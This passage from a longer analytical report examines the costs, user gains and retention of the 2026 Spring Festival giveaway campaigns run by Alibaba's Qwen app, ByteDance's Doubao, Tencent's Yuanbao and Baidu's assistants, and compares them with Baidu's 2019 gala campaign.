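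People could spend the new vouchers on film tickets, tourist attractions, hotels and flights, as well as food and groceries. Alibaba had listed film and travel bookings when it announced the campaign (TechNode, *Alibaba's Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign*, 2026), but the first vouchers didn't cover them. More than 40 travel brands, including China Eastern Airlines and Shanghai Disney Resort, added discounts of up to 300 yuan on a single purchase, which users could combine with a voucher.

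A 25-yuan voucher can pay for a whole milk tea but only a small part of a flight. Someone who booked a flight through the app spent mostly their own money, so a travel order is better evidence that the person found the assistant useful than an order for a free drink is.

An unnamed insider told Deep News that Alibaba decided to issue the super vouchers because the first wave was so popular. If that is right, the original plan didn't include them, and Alibaba chose to spend more when the announced pool may already have been empty.

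Alibaba also extended the expiry date of the first vouchers from 23 to 28 February and then to 3 March, while the super vouchers were valid until 30 April. Each extension probably raised the campaign's cost, because fewer vouchers expired unused.

### From 20 million orders a day to under 7 million

Wang (2026), writing for Alibaba's news site, dates the first 120 million orders to the six days from 6 to 11 February, an average of 20 million a day. Alibaba announced the 120 million total on 12 February, according to Dow Jones' *Alibaba Rakes in Orders as It Looks to Expand AI Beyond Bots*. Wallstreetcn gives seven days for the same orders, but it also counts 12 February in the following period, so Alibaba's dates are better.

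The total of nearly 200 million comes from data released on 23 February, according to Hangzhou government's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026). Subtracting the first 120 million leaves fewer than 80 million for the 12 days from 12 to 23 February, or under 7 million a day. Daily orders had fallen by about two-thirds. (If the count stopped at the end of the 22nd, the later average was at most about 7.3 million, which hardly changes the picture.)

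Some of this fall was bound to happen, because many people who wanted a free drink had already had one, and those who had recruited everyone they knew couldn't earn many more vouchers. The calendar probably mattered too. Four of the first six days were working days, when people could order tea to the office. Most of the later period fell in the holiday, when offices close and many shop workers and couriers go home.

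The extensions may also have moved some orders past 23 February, since people no longer had to hurry. Even so, the second wave clearly didn't match the first, although it offered more things to buy. Still, 7 million orders a day was several times the one million Alibaba said it had expected on the opening day.

### What people bought

Drinks were the largest known category. People used the app to order 55.2 million cups of milk tea, 35.2 million of fruit tea and 11.4 million of coffee, about 102 million in all, according to Wallstreetcn.

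The share of the 200 million orders that were for drinks depends on how many cups each order contained. Drinks made up about half of all orders if each drinks order was for one cup, but only about a quarter if each was for two, which a 25-yuan voucher would often cover at a cheap chain.

The Hangzhou government reports that people bought more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs, as much as a medium-sized county eats in a year. At 1.5 kilograms per order, that would be about two million orders, or 1 percent of the total. Meals, groceries and New Year goods presumably account for most of the rest, but Alibaba doesn't seem to have published a full breakdown.

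Alibaba published some large growth rates. Film ticket purchases rose 372-fold, transport bookings more than sevenfold and ticket orders 22-fold in two days, according to KrASIA's *Qwen sees 130 million AI shoppers*. AI orders from China's smaller cities rose 782-fold, according to 环球网's *全国政协委员陆铭:千问春节下单近2亿次,证明“AI+消费”巨大潜力*.

These growth rates are hard to interpret without the starting numbers. A 372-fold rise in film tickets bought through the app would mean 37,200 a day if people had been buying 100, or 3.7 million if they had been buying 10,000. The starting number was probably small, because Alibaba had only just connected its ticketing service, Damai, to the app. If orders from the smaller cities reached five million a day after a 782-fold rise, they started from about 6,400.

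New Year is also a peak season for travel and films in China, so bookings would have risen without any vouchers. Wallstreetcn reports that bookings rose month on month by 540 percent for flights, 161 percent for hotels and 2,429 percent for attractions. It is impossible to tell how much of that growth came from the app and how much from the season without a comparison with Fliggy's ordinary bookings.

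### Who ordered

By 17 February, more than 130 million people had tried shopping through the app's AI for the first time, according to Alibaba figures reported by KrASIA. Some accounts gave this figure as the number of orders instead. Deep News' *Alibaba's AI Assistant Qwen Processes Over 130 Million Orders During Spring Festival* cites a note by the investment bank Jefferies for the order count.

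The order totals make that reading unlikely. If the app had taken only 130 million orders by the 17th, it would have taken about 10 million in the six days after the 11th and nearly 70 million in the six days after that. Orders would have jumped sevenfold just after Alibaba stopped giving out the second set of vouchers. The Hangzhou government's remark that roughly one in ten people in China tried the service also fits a count of 130 million people.

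Nearly 200 million orders from 130 million people is an average of about 1.5 each. Since a person could collect up to 31 vouchers, and some certainly used many of them, most of the others must have ordered only once. The average isn't exact, because the two totals end on different days and some people who "tried" AI shopping may not have completed an order. Still, it suggests that the campaign introduced a very large number of people to ordering by AI, but that few of them did it many times.

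Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas, as was already the case in the first six days, before the public holiday. This was a good result for a new kind of app, but roughly half of China's population lives in such places, so it does not necessarily show unusual popularity outside the cities. Some of these customers were probably city workers who had travelled home early. Deep News mentions users who planned to collect their vouchers at family gatherings and class reunions.

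Wang reports that about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase of any kind through the app between 6 and 11 February. Over the whole campaign, more than four million people in that age group ordered through the app, including people who had been shopping online for years.

Dividing the smaller count by the larger suggests that almost 40 percent of the older customers were new to online shopping. The true share could be higher, because the smaller count stops on 11 February, before the larger one does.

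Wang presents the first-time buyers as evidence that the app was "democratizing access" for older people. Speaking to an assistant may well be easier for someone who struggles with menus and small print. But Alibaba can only see purchases on its own services, so some of the 1.56 million may have shopped elsewhere before or through a relative's account. Families also had a reason to put the app on a grandparent's phone, because each new user earned vouchers for two people, and in some of these cases the grandchild probably placed the order.

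Only about 3 percent of the 130 million first-time AI shoppers, or nearly four million people, were 60 or over, according to 环球网's *春节集中“上新” AI产品成热门“电子年货*. More than a fifth of China's population is that old. The 环球网 report also says that over 40 percent of users were born in 2000 or later.

Lu Ming, an economist and member of China's national political advisory body, told 环球网 that the nearly 200 million orders fully proved the potential of "AI plus consumption". He said an order took only two or three turns of conversation and saved more than half the usual steps. That comparison is a little generous, since typing a sentence takes longer than tapping a button. The orders show that ordinary customers could buy things through an assistant and that Alibaba could handle this on a very large scale. They are much weaker evidence that people prefer to shop this way, because Alibaba was paying up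 to 25 yuan to anyone who did.

### What the campaign cost

Wu Jia said on 15 February, without giving a figure, that Alibaba had already spent significantly more than the announced 3 billion yuan because so many people had taken part. (Deep News' translation mistakenly gives the announced sum as 30 billion yuan.)

Morgan Stanley estimated that Alibaba had probably spent more than 5 billion yuan, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of its analysis. The bank multiplied 200 million orders by 25 yuan to get 5 billion, then added an unspecified amount for other marketing. The total would be more than three-fifths of the roughly 8 billion yuan it estimated for all four companies.

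The calculation assumes that every order used a voucher and that every voucher saved the customer the full 25 yuan. The first assumption is fairly reasonable because anyone who updated the app received a voucher, the average customer ordered only 1.5 times, and people had little reason to order tea through a new assistant at full price.

The assumption that each order used the full 25 yuan is more doubtful. A voucher took up to 25 yuan off an order, but many drinks cost less than that. The Americano that 懒人 later ordered through an AI agent cost 13.9 yuan. Many customers no doubt added a second cup or a snack to use up the rest, but someone who wanted one cheap coffee would have left part of the voucher unspent.

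The table shows how the total changes with these assumptions, if the number of orders is rounded to 200 million.

| Share of orders using a voucher | Average saving per voucher | Cost of vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 25 yuan | 5.0 billion yuan |
| 100 percent | 20 yuan | 4.0 billion yuan |
| 80 percent | 25 yuan | 4.0 billion yuan |
| 80 percent | 20 yuan | 3.2 billion yuan |
| 100 percent | 15 yuan | 3.0 billion yuan |

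Wu Jia's statement helps to narrow this down. If orders after 11 February ran at their average pace, the app had taken about 147 million by the end of the 15th. If vouchers alone had cost more than 3 billion yuan by then, Alibaba must have paid an average of over 20 yuan per order. At that rate, 200 million orders would cost about 4.1 billion yuan. This estimate assumes that Wu's "investment" meant only vouchers, but it may also have included advertising, cash and computing.

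The vouchers seem most likely to have cost 4 to 5 billion yuan by 23 February, or about 31 to 38 yuan for each of the 130 million first-time AI shoppers.

The full cost could be higher than Morgan Stanley's estimate of 5 billion yuan. The bank's calculation leaves out the orders people placed with vouchers after 23 February, cash red packets, any extra delivery subsidies and the computing needed to answer billions of requests. But shops may have paid for part of the discounts, and Alibaba presumably earned some commission on the sales. Without a figure from the company, it is only safe to say that the campaign cost considerably more than 3 billion yuan.

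### The March-quarter accounts

The campaign was part of a much larger rise in Alibaba's spending. Sales and marketing expenses rose by 17.2 billion yuan, from 36.2 billion in January to March 2025 to 53.4 billion in the same months of 2026. In its results, published on 13 May, Alibaba attributed the increase mainly to its fast-delivery business, which it calls quick commerce, and to acquiring users for the Qwen app. It did not say how much of the increase came from each, or give the campaign's cost separately.

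If the campaign cost 5 billion yuan and Alibaba recorded all of it as marketing, it would account for about 29 percent of the increase. The real share was probably smaller because of an accounting change. A company that earns 10 yuan from a merchant and gives back 4 can report either 10 yuan of revenue and 4 of marketing expense, or 6 yuan of revenue and no marketing expense. The profit is the same either way.

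During the quarter, Alibaba began deducting certain merchant subsidies from revenue in this way. Alibaba says the affected revenue, mostly from merchants' advertising and fees, grew by 1 percent but would have grown by 8 percent without the change. The 7-point difference, applied to the previous year's 72.2 billion yuan, is about 5 billion yuan. Under the old accounting, sales and marketing expenses would therefore have risen by roughly 22 billion yuan, and a 5-billion-yuan campaign would explain less than a quarter of the increase.

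Some of the cost of the free tea may not appear under marketing. Alibaba deducts some subsidies from the fast-delivery revenue it reports, and it doesn't explain how it recorded vouchers that customers received from the Qwen app and spent on Taobao Instant Commerce.

Alibaba reports the Qwen app's business group in a mixed division called "All others", together with Hema, Amap and several other businesses. That division's loss grew from 3.4 billion to 21.2 billion yuan, measured by adjusted EBITA, which excludes interest, tax, amortisation and some other items. Alibaba attributed the increase mainly to its investment in "technology businesses", including the cost of winning Qwen users.

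This increase of 17.7 billion is close to the increase in marketing expenses, but the two can't be added, because money spent on advertising the Qwen app counts in both. The division's loss is somewhat more useful for judging what Alibaba spent on the app, since the fast-delivery business belongs to a different division. Even a campaign of 5 billion yuan would explain only 28 percent of the increase in that loss. The rest may include a good deal of other spending on the Qwen app, such as advertising before and after the holiday, but Alibaba's explanation is too broad to show how much.

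Alibaba as a whole went from an operating profit of 28.5 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025 to a loss of 848 million. Spending 5 billion less on vouchers would have kept it in profit, but would have offset only about a sixth of the fall. Free cash flow, the money left after running the business and investing in equipment, went from an inflow of 3.7 billion yuan to an outflow of 17.3 billion. Alibaba attributed the quarter's outflow mainly to spending on Qwen users, fast delivery and cloud infrastructure. For the full financial year's outflow of 46.6 billion, it named only fast delivery and cloud infrastructure.

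Alibaba could easily afford all this. It ended March with 520.8 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments, about a hundred times the higher estimate of the campaign's cost. Its shares rose after the results, which KrASIA attributed to strong growth in the cloud business. Eddie Wu told investors that the company's main aims were to increase use of its AI and strengthen its cloud business, and that "margin is still secondary".

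## Doubao at the Spring Festival Gala

Doubao had its busiest day on 16 February, when the hosts of CCTV's New Year's Eve gala repeatedly invited viewers to open the app and make a greeting or a portrait, with no purchase required. QuestMobile counted more than 144 million Doubao users that day, about twice as many as the Qwen app had on its best day, though other trackers' figures differ. Alibaba appears to have spent the most, but this is uncertain because ByteDance didn't disclose a total budget.

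### The gala partnership

ByteDance was the gala's exclusive AI cloud partner. In that role, according to Stock News' *AI Takes Center Stage at Horse Year Gala with "Doubao" Cameo* (2026), ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, helped create stage visuals, improved the speech of the robots that performed, ran the computing behind Doubao's activities for viewers, and produced live subtitles for the gala's stream on Douyin. It had already handled 70.3 billion red packet interactions on Douyin during the 2021 gala, according to Zhang and Xing.

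Viewers, however, mostly saw the Doubao app, which overshadowed Volcano Engine by appearing on screen repeatedly, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). When her grandson comes to visit in one sketch, a grandmother first takes a picture with her phone and asks Doubao a question. Below the live stream, a feature named "Doubao Interpretation" explained the symbolism of some of the acts.

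Some acts also demonstrated what ByteDance's software could do. About a month before the show, the directors asked Volcano Engine to animate an ink painting of horses. Its engineers were only about 30 percent of the way through training a new video model, Seedance 2.0. Cheng's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* says they made dozens of versions a week, sometimes more than 100, until they had a minute-long sequence. After another segment, the hosts revealed that Doubao's image and video tools had generated the visuals. Viewers could then make their own pictures in the app.

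The partnership didn't exclude every rival from the gala. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, promoted its health assistant, Afu, partly through a gala sketch about a blood pressure monitor, according to Diandian's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026). (The "tofu buns" are Doubao, whose name means "bean bun".) The Qwen app instead sponsored the New Year shows of Dragon TV in Shanghai and the regional broadcasters of Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan.

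CCTV's show was by far the most valuable of these. Its parent company counted 677 million viewers across all platforms by midnight, according to China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026). That figure may count people twice if they watched on both a television and a phone.

### What viewers did

ByteDance said the next day that Doubao had recorded 1.9 billion interactions and that people had made more than 50 million avatars and more than 100 million greetings. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says these totals cover only the broadcast, which lasted almost five hours, while Cheng says the 1.9 billion covers all of New Year's Eve.

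Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge* explains that the total of 1.9 billion interactions includes everything from tapping a prompt to generating a response. The 144 million users averaged about 13 interactions each, but only about one greeting or picture each. Most interactions must therefore have been something else, such as ordinary questions or steps towards a finished greeting.

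The busiest minute came at 9:46 p.m., after a host invited viewers to join in, when ByteDance's models processed 63.3 billion tokens. Running the models takes far more computing power than handing out red packets. A Volcano Engine executive estimated that generating a picture requires about ten TOPS (trillion operations per second), and a red packet less than one ten-thousandth of a TOPS. Cheng calls this a difference of millions of times, but the executive's figures show only that it is more than 100,000 times.

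Even so, the load wasn't extraordinary for ByteDance. In December its models were already processing 50 to 63 trillion tokens a day, depending on the source, for Doubao and for outside companies that use them, an average of 35 to 44 billion a minute. The gala peak was less than twice that average if the figure covers all the same customers, but if it covers only Doubao's users that night, the total load may have more than doubled.

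ByteDance also knew seven weeks in advance when traffic would surge, and it has reportedly bought more AI chips than any other Chinese company, according to Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026). Accounts of the night mention no breakdown like the Qwen app's.

### Small cash packets and expensive devices

The gala was the second phase of Doubao's giveaway. From 13 February, people could enter a draw for cash by using the app's New Year features to make a greeting, portrait, card or video. On gala night Doubao held three rounds of draws, with more than 100,000 devices and cash packets of up to 8,888 yuan as prizes.

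Doubao's lottery advertised a prize of 8,888 yuan, but most winners got very little cash. In the first phase, users mostly reported winning between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, and 1.66 and 1.88 yuan were common, according to Deep News. (Six and eight are lucky numbers in China.) A few reported packets of 66.6 or 88.8 yuan. Even 8.88 yuan is about a third of the full value of one Qwen voucher.

The Information reported that the devices included humanoid robots, drones, 3D printers and electric cars. Caixin mentions an Audi and the right to use a Mercedes-Benz, both with in-car assistants that run on Doubao's model, which also provides the robots' voices. Winners would therefore keep using ByteDance's technology after the holiday. But if all of the day's 144 million users had entered once, each would have had only about a one in 1,400 chance of getting a device.

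### Making a greeting and ordering a tea

A user only had to open Doubao and ask for a greeting. Getting a free tea from the Qwen app required a delivery address, a working Alipay account, an open shop and a courier, and a new user could give up at any of these points. The difference was larger on New Year's Eve, when many shops close and nearly everyone sends greetings. ByteDance needed only enough computing power to serve more users, while Alibaba also depended on how many drinks the tea shops could make.

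The two offers also introduced people to different habits. After making a portrait with Doubao, people can return the next day for another picture or help with a letter at no cost. Those who ordered a free tea through the Qwen app know that ordering by chat works, but they have to pay for the next one and can buy it just as easily in Taobao. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) mentions a loyal Doubao user who tried the Qwen app only for the free milk tea.

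This advantage had limits. Most people send New Year greetings once a year, and many of those who made one with Doubao presumably wanted to enter the draw. An order was also worth more to Alibaba than a greeting was to ByteDance, because the customer had set up payment and delivery in the app and might later place orders that earned Alibaba money.

The time people spent in each app fits this contrast. In the week of 16 to 22 February, Doubao's users averaged 8.7 minutes a day, down from 10.2 before the campaign, while the Qwen app's average fell from 6.3 minutes to 3, according to Wallstreetcn. Wallstreetcn takes the short visits as a sign of low-quality participation, which is a little unfair to a shopping assistant meant to finish an errand quickly. But three minutes leaves little time for anything else, so most visitors probably weren't discovering other uses for the Qwen app.

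### Doubao's head start

Doubao had 227 million monthly users by December 2025, according to Caixin. QuestMobile counted about 84 million daily users on 10 February, three days before the cash draws began. That was about 10 million more than the Qwen app had at its peak, so by this count Doubao would have stayed ahead even without the gala.

AICPB.com's figures differ from QuestMobile's. Pan and Goh, citing the firm's data for Reuters, reported that Doubao's daily users passed 100 million on 16 February, about four times the early-February level. That implies only about 25 million daily users in early February, which would make the gala responsible for most of Doubao's users that day. QuestMobile's starting point is more believable. TechNode (2025) reported that people familiar with ByteDance's internal data had put Doubao above 100 million daily users in December, and nothing suggests that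 three-quarters of them had left by February.

ByteDance built this base largely by sending people to Doubao from Douyin and its news app, Toutiao. TechNode's sources said ByteDance had spent less on marketing Doubao than on any of its other products that reached 100 million daily users. In 2025 Yuanbao, Afu and the Qwen app were the three biggest advertisers among Chinese AI apps, according to Caixin, yet all had fewer users than Doubao. Doubao's marketing spending was low partly because ByteDance can promote it on Douyin without paying another company, and the revenue ByteDance gives up by not selling that space isn't counted as spending.

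Douyin can bring people to an app but can't make them return. Caixin attributes Doubao's lead in use and retention to features such as voice chat, AI video and support for Chinese dialects. These suit people who want to chat or amuse themselves and may find typing a chore. Doubao's users are spread fairly evenly across age groups, with a much higher share over 50 than is usual for such apps, while the Qwen app's holiday users included many people aged 24 to 30, according to Diandian. Because older people already used Doubao, it was a good fit for the gala, which families watch together.

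Doubao's head start also helps to explain why it was only third on Apple's free chart in China on 17 February, the day after the gala, behind Afu and Yuanbao and just ahead of the Qwen app. The chart mostly reflects new downloads, and many of the people who opened Doubao during the gala already had it on their phones.

### New models for the holiday

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 12 February and a new family of language models, Doubao 2.0, two days later. It also updated its image model, Seedream. A year earlier, according to GDN Online, DeepSeek had become world-famous during the holiday and caught ByteDance and Alibaba off guard. This time several Chinese companies timed their releases for the holiday. Alibaba released its Qwen3.5-Plus model around New Year's Eve.

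ByteDance designed Doubao 2.0 for long tasks with many steps. The company said the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Reuters reported. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) says such models can contribute to work like scientific research and complex software development, which takes more ability than most people would have needed to make a New Year greeting.

Seedance 2.0 probably did more to attract ordinary users, because anyone can judge a video. ByteDance said the model could turn a fairly simple request into a clip of 15 to 30 seconds, with sound, camera movement and characters who look the same from shot to shot. Clips spread on American social media before the gala. Hollywood complained that users had made videos with copyrighted characters, and in March ByteDance halted the model's international release.

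Diandian credits Seedance with keeping Doubao's downloads high after the holiday, when the app reached the top of Apple's free chart. This is plausible because the prizes had ended by then. But Seedance, Doubao 2.0 and the gala all came within five days, so download figures alone can't show how much each contributed. Doubao kept growing after that week, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) put it above 200 million daily users by September.

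### Did Alibaba have the biggest budget?

Alibaba announced the largest giveaway for any of the four AI assistants. Deep News' *Lunar New Year Red Packets Exceed 8 Billion* reports that JD.com also announced 3 billion yuan in red packets and prizes, but for its shopping app. It is much less clear how much Alibaba and ByteDance actually spent, because ByteDance gave no total and the outside estimates cover different things.

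| Source | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Company announcements | No total | 3 billion yuan |
| Caixin | 1 billion yuan for the gala partnership | 3 billion yuan, the announced pool |
| 36Kr | 2 to 3 billion yuan expected for gala sponsorship | No comparable figure |
| Morgan Stanley | Far more than 1.5 billion yuan in total | Probably more than 5 billion yuan |
| DataEye | 1.5 to 2 billion yuan in total | 6 billion yuan |

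The price of the gala partnership is the largest uncertainty. 36Kr, a Chinese business news outlet, reported an expected price range whose upper end is three times Caixin's figure. Even Caixin's figure is more than three times the roughly 270 million yuan Alibaba paid for its 2016 gala partnership. It is also unclear whether either outlet's figure includes the prizes.

Morgan Stanley's figure of "far more than 1.5 billion" yuan for ByteDance is a minimum, since the bank valued the devices alone at about 1.5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. Its estimate of more than 8 billion yuan for all four companies includes 5 billion for Alibaba, 1 billion for Tencent, 500 million for Baidu and only 1.5 billion for ByteDance. That total apparently leaves out the gala fee and Doubao's cash packets.

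The 1.5 billion yuan value given for the devices is doubtful. It averages 15,000 yuan for each of the 100,000 prizes, which is reasonable for a robot but high for many drones and 3D printers. Manufacturers may also have given ByteDance a discount in return for the publicity.

Estimates from DataEye, a Chinese research firm cited by Diandian, also put Alibaba well ahead in spending. DataEye's figures for Doubao, the Qwen app and Yuanbao add up to at most 9 billion yuan, but Diandian says the three together spent more than 10 billion, so DataEye's figures are best read as rough guesses.

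Alibaba very likely gave users more than ByteDance did. Alibaba's vouchers probably cost 4 to 5 billion yuan, while Doubao's devices were worth perhaps 1.5 billion. Doubao's cash packets probably added much less, since even 2 yuan for each of 144 million people would total under 300 million yuan.

The comparison of total spending is less certain. If ByteDance paid 3 billion yuan for the gala and another 1.8 billion for the devices and cash, its campaign cost 4.8 billion, about as much as Alibaba's vouchers. Alibaba also paid for advertising and four regional galas, so it probably spent more overall, but perhaps not much more. If Caixin's figure for the partnership is right, ByteDance's total was closer to 2.8 billion. None of these estimates includes the value of Doubao's promotion on Douyin.

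## The cash campaigns of Tencent and Baidu

Tencent's giveaway was worth 1 billion yuan and Baidu's 500 million, compared with Alibaba's 3 billion. App use was far from proportional to these amounts. Tencent's Yuanbao gained more than 30 million daily users in about two weeks and then lost nearly all of them. Baidu's separate assistant app gained about 200,000.

### How Yuanbao paid out a billion yuan

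From 1 February, people could draw for cash on an event page in Yuanbao. New draws became available every midnight, and some users stayed up for them. Users could earn more draws by completing tasks, such as making a picture with the app's AI tools.

The largest prize was a "Little Horse Card" worth 10,000 yuan. Someone revealed the first one 44 seconds after the campaign opened, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*. On New Year's Eve Tencent released 100 new cards, and users claimed them all within eight hours. If these were also worth 10,000 yuan each, they cost Tencent 1 million yuan, a thousandth of the pool.

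To unlock other packets, users had to talk to the assistant by giving it a phrase containing "horse" (it was the Year of the Horse), reciting poetry or solving a maths problem. They did so 64 million times. People could also pass packets on to friends, and more than 34 million people received one this way, even though WeChat restricted Yuanbao's links from the fourth day.

By midnight on 17 February, Tencent had counted more than 3.6 billion draws and more than 1 billion AI tasks. The draw count mostly measures how often people pressed a button. Even if Tencent had paid out the entire pool through draws, the average draw would have won 0.28 yuan.

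The billion tasks are better evidence of interest in the assistant, because users had to do something with AI to complete each one. But Tencent rewarded the tasks with extra draws, and users could complete one by doing little more than choosing from over 400 ready-made templates. The favourite template in every age group was "Money Full Bag".

On 6 February, Tencent also reported that average daily time per user in Yuanbao had risen by more than 80 percent since the start of the month, according to Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App*. QuestMobile instead recorded averages of 6.7, 5.8 and 7 minutes a day in the three weeks from 2 February, about a third less than in January, Wallstreetcn reports. Tencent's claim came directly after one about new users, so it may describe only them. For users as a whole, QuestMobile's lower figure is more believable,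 since people who come for a quick prize draw usually bring the average down.

### After the cash stopped

On 18 February Tencent announced that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users and reached 114 million monthly users (KrASIA's *Yuanbao exceeds 50 million DAUs*). QuestMobile reported a lower peak of 40.5 million daily users on 16 February, up from about 7 million in January.

Some of those extra 33.5 million people already used Yuanbao occasionally. Sun (2026), a commentator for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that QuestMobile counted 20.84 million weekly users at the end of 2025. If all of them had opened the app on 16 February, they would have accounted for about 14 million of the increase. The other 20 million or so must have been newcomers or people who had stopped using it.

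The main draws ended on 17 February, although Tencent dropped random packets into Yuanbao's group chats on the 21st. Daily users then fell almost to their earlier level, according to Morgan Stanley's analysis in Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). Pan and Goh, using AICPB.com's figures, also found that Yuanbao had the sharpest fall of the three apps surveyed.

This fall does not appear in the weekly figures. Yuanbao's weekly users peaked at 56 million in the week of 16 to 22 February, as people were leaving. That figure includes everyone who came only on Monday the 16th, the last big day of draws.

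The end of the cash was probably the main cause, but Yuanbao also faced competition. Diandian links a continuous decline in Yuanbao's App Store downloads to two later rival campaigns, the Qwen app's milk tea giveaway from 6 February and then Doubao's gala night. The daily count still rose until New Year's Eve, which suggests that the draws were bringing back people who already had the app while fewer new users arrived.

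Sun had predicted the outcome two days into the campaign. *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway* (2026) argues that WeChat's 2015 red packets tied people to its payment service through the bank cards they linked, but that cash from an AI assistant creates no such tie, so "the day the red envelopes run out is the day users leave".

That part of the argument has held up well. Sun's claim that users stay with whichever model is most intelligent is less convincing. Sun's examples are writing a complex program and analysing a 500-page business plan, which few people need to do over the New Year holiday, and Doubao owes much of its popularity to simpler features such as voice chat. But Yuanbao's history partly supports Sun's claim. Caixin reported that the app's daily users had earlier risen tenfold after Tencent added DeepSeek's admired model.

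Tencent seems to have accepted that the app itself was the problem. Its president, Martin Lau, said on a results call in March that the company was still looking for Yuanbao's "product market fit", meaning a use that enough people want the app for. Tencent had spent 18 billion yuan on Yuanbao and its Hunyuan language models in 2025 and planned to more than double its spending on these and other new AI products in 2026. The red packets were therefore a small part of the cost of building an assistant. By November, Tencent had substantially cut spending on Yuanbao because the app had not met expectations, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

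### Baidu's two assistants

Baidu gave out its 500 million yuan from 26 January to 12 March through its main search app and a separate assistant app. Users collected cards, guessed passwords from pictures, identified objects with the phone's camera and made AI videos. Baidu was also the chief AI partner of Beijing's regional New Year gala, which had a much smaller audience than CCTV's.

On 10 February Baidu announced that monthly users of Ernie Assistant had grown fourfold. QuestMobile never counted more than 826,000 daily users for the Wenxin app (Wenxin is the Chinese name for Ernie). Both figures can be right because Ernie Assistant and the Wenxin app are different products.

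Ernie Assistant is part of the main Baidu app and its search page. Someone who searches there for New Year's Eve recipes gets an answer from the assistant without downloading anything, as 环球网 explained. The Wenxin app is a separate download that people have to choose to open. The gap between the two figures is also wider because one is monthly and the other daily.

The fourfold growth is very weak evidence of the red packets' effect. 环球网 reports it as growth over the previous year. Caixin's summary left out that comparison and said the number had quadrupled since the promotion began about two weeks earlier, which is hardly possible. According to Baidu (2026), the assistant already had 202 million monthly users in December. Four times that would be 808 million, well above the 679 million people who used the whole Baidu app that month. If the assistant had about 50 million users in early 2025,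 it had already quadrupled before Baidu gave away any money.

The Wenxin app grew a little during the campaign. Its peak of 826,000 daily users was 32 percent above its average for the year so far, and its weekly users reached 3.4 million, up 55 percent. The following week, daily users fell 18 percent and weekly users fell 27 percent. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026), which used data from the tracker MoonFox, likewise described a short download boom that faded after the holiday.

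According to QuestMobile, use of the main Baidu app declined week by week from the start of the year, even though Baidu was also giving away cash. It might have declined faster without the campaign. But the app already had 679 million monthly users, which left few people to recruit, and the campaign's 500 million yuan came to less than 1 yuan per user.

Putting the assistant inside an app that people already use may still have been the better idea. Tencent later did the same with Xiaowei, an assistant built into WeChat, which had 30 million daily users by November while still in testing, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯刘炽平：微信“小微”日活达3000万* (2026). That is nearly as many as Yuanbao gained at the height of its giveaway. Lau expected Xiaowei to cost less per quarter after its full release than Yuanbao had earlier in the year.

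### What the money bought

QuestMobile's counts allow a rough comparison of the three companies that announced a total.

| Campaign | Announced sum | Daily users added at the peak | Announced sum per added user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Wenxin app | 500 million yuan | 0.2 million | about 2,500 yuan |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 33.5 million | about 30 yuan |
| Alibaba, Qwen app | 3 billion yuan | 56.5 million | about 53 yuan |

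Companies that announced more money gained more users, but not in proportion. Tencent announced twice as much as Baidu and gained about 170 times as many daily users, while Alibaba announced three times as much as Tencent and gained 1.7 times as many. The order of the top two is uncertain, because AICPB.com's figures show Tencent's Yuanbao gaining more users than the Qwen app.

The table somewhat overstates Baidu's cost per user, since much of its cash presumably went to people in the main app. It understates Alibaba's, which was probably 70 to 90 yuan for the vouchers alone. Using peak user numbers also makes Tencent's spending look more effective than it was, because most of the users it paid 30 yuan each for left within days.

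### Baidu's 2019 gala giveaway

Baidu had learned from its 2019 campaign that such users can leave quickly. That year it sponsored the red packets at CCTV's Spring Festival Gala, and the hosts repeatedly told viewers to collect their money through the Baidu app. Baidu gave away 1 billion yuan over the holiday, most of it during the show, according to Caixin Global's *China's Internet Giants Hand Out Billions of Yuan in Digital Red Envelopes* (2019). The full marketing campaign cost 1.9 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2019).

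The app had 161 million daily users in December 2018 and, by Baidu's count, around 300 million during the gala on 4 February. In March it had 174 million, according to Baidu (2019). The app had kept 13 million of the about 139 million users it added on the night, or 9 percent.

Even 9 percent is probably too high, because the app was already growing. Its daily users in December were up 24 percent from a year earlier. At that rate it would have reached about 169 million in March without the gala, so the campaign would have added only 5 million users, at a cost to Baidu of roughly 350 yuan each. By December 2019 the app had 195 million daily users, but its annual growth had slowed to 21 percent (Baidu), so the gala doesn't seem to have produced lasting faster growth.

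Baidu's finance chief called the campaign successful but acknowledged that it had reduced profit margins. The company lost 327 million yuan that quarter, its first quarterly loss in nearly 15 years. Daily users of Haokan, Baidu's short-video app, grew 16 percent from the previous quarter. Caixin Global overstated the campaign's effect by reporting a 768 percent rise after the gala, which was the growth over a whole year.

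Yuanbao's fall suggests that being a new kind of assistant made little difference when cash was the attraction. Yuanbao might have had a better chance of surprising people than the Baidu app did in 2019, when Baidu's was a familiar search app and most viewers had probably made up their minds about it long before the gala.

### Cash and vouchers compared

In a cash draw, a user taps a button, wins a small sum and moves it to a WeChat wallet. Alibaba's vouchers took more effort to use because the user had to complete a whole order. Cash should therefore attract more people for the same money, and Yuanbao's lower cost per added user is consistent with that.

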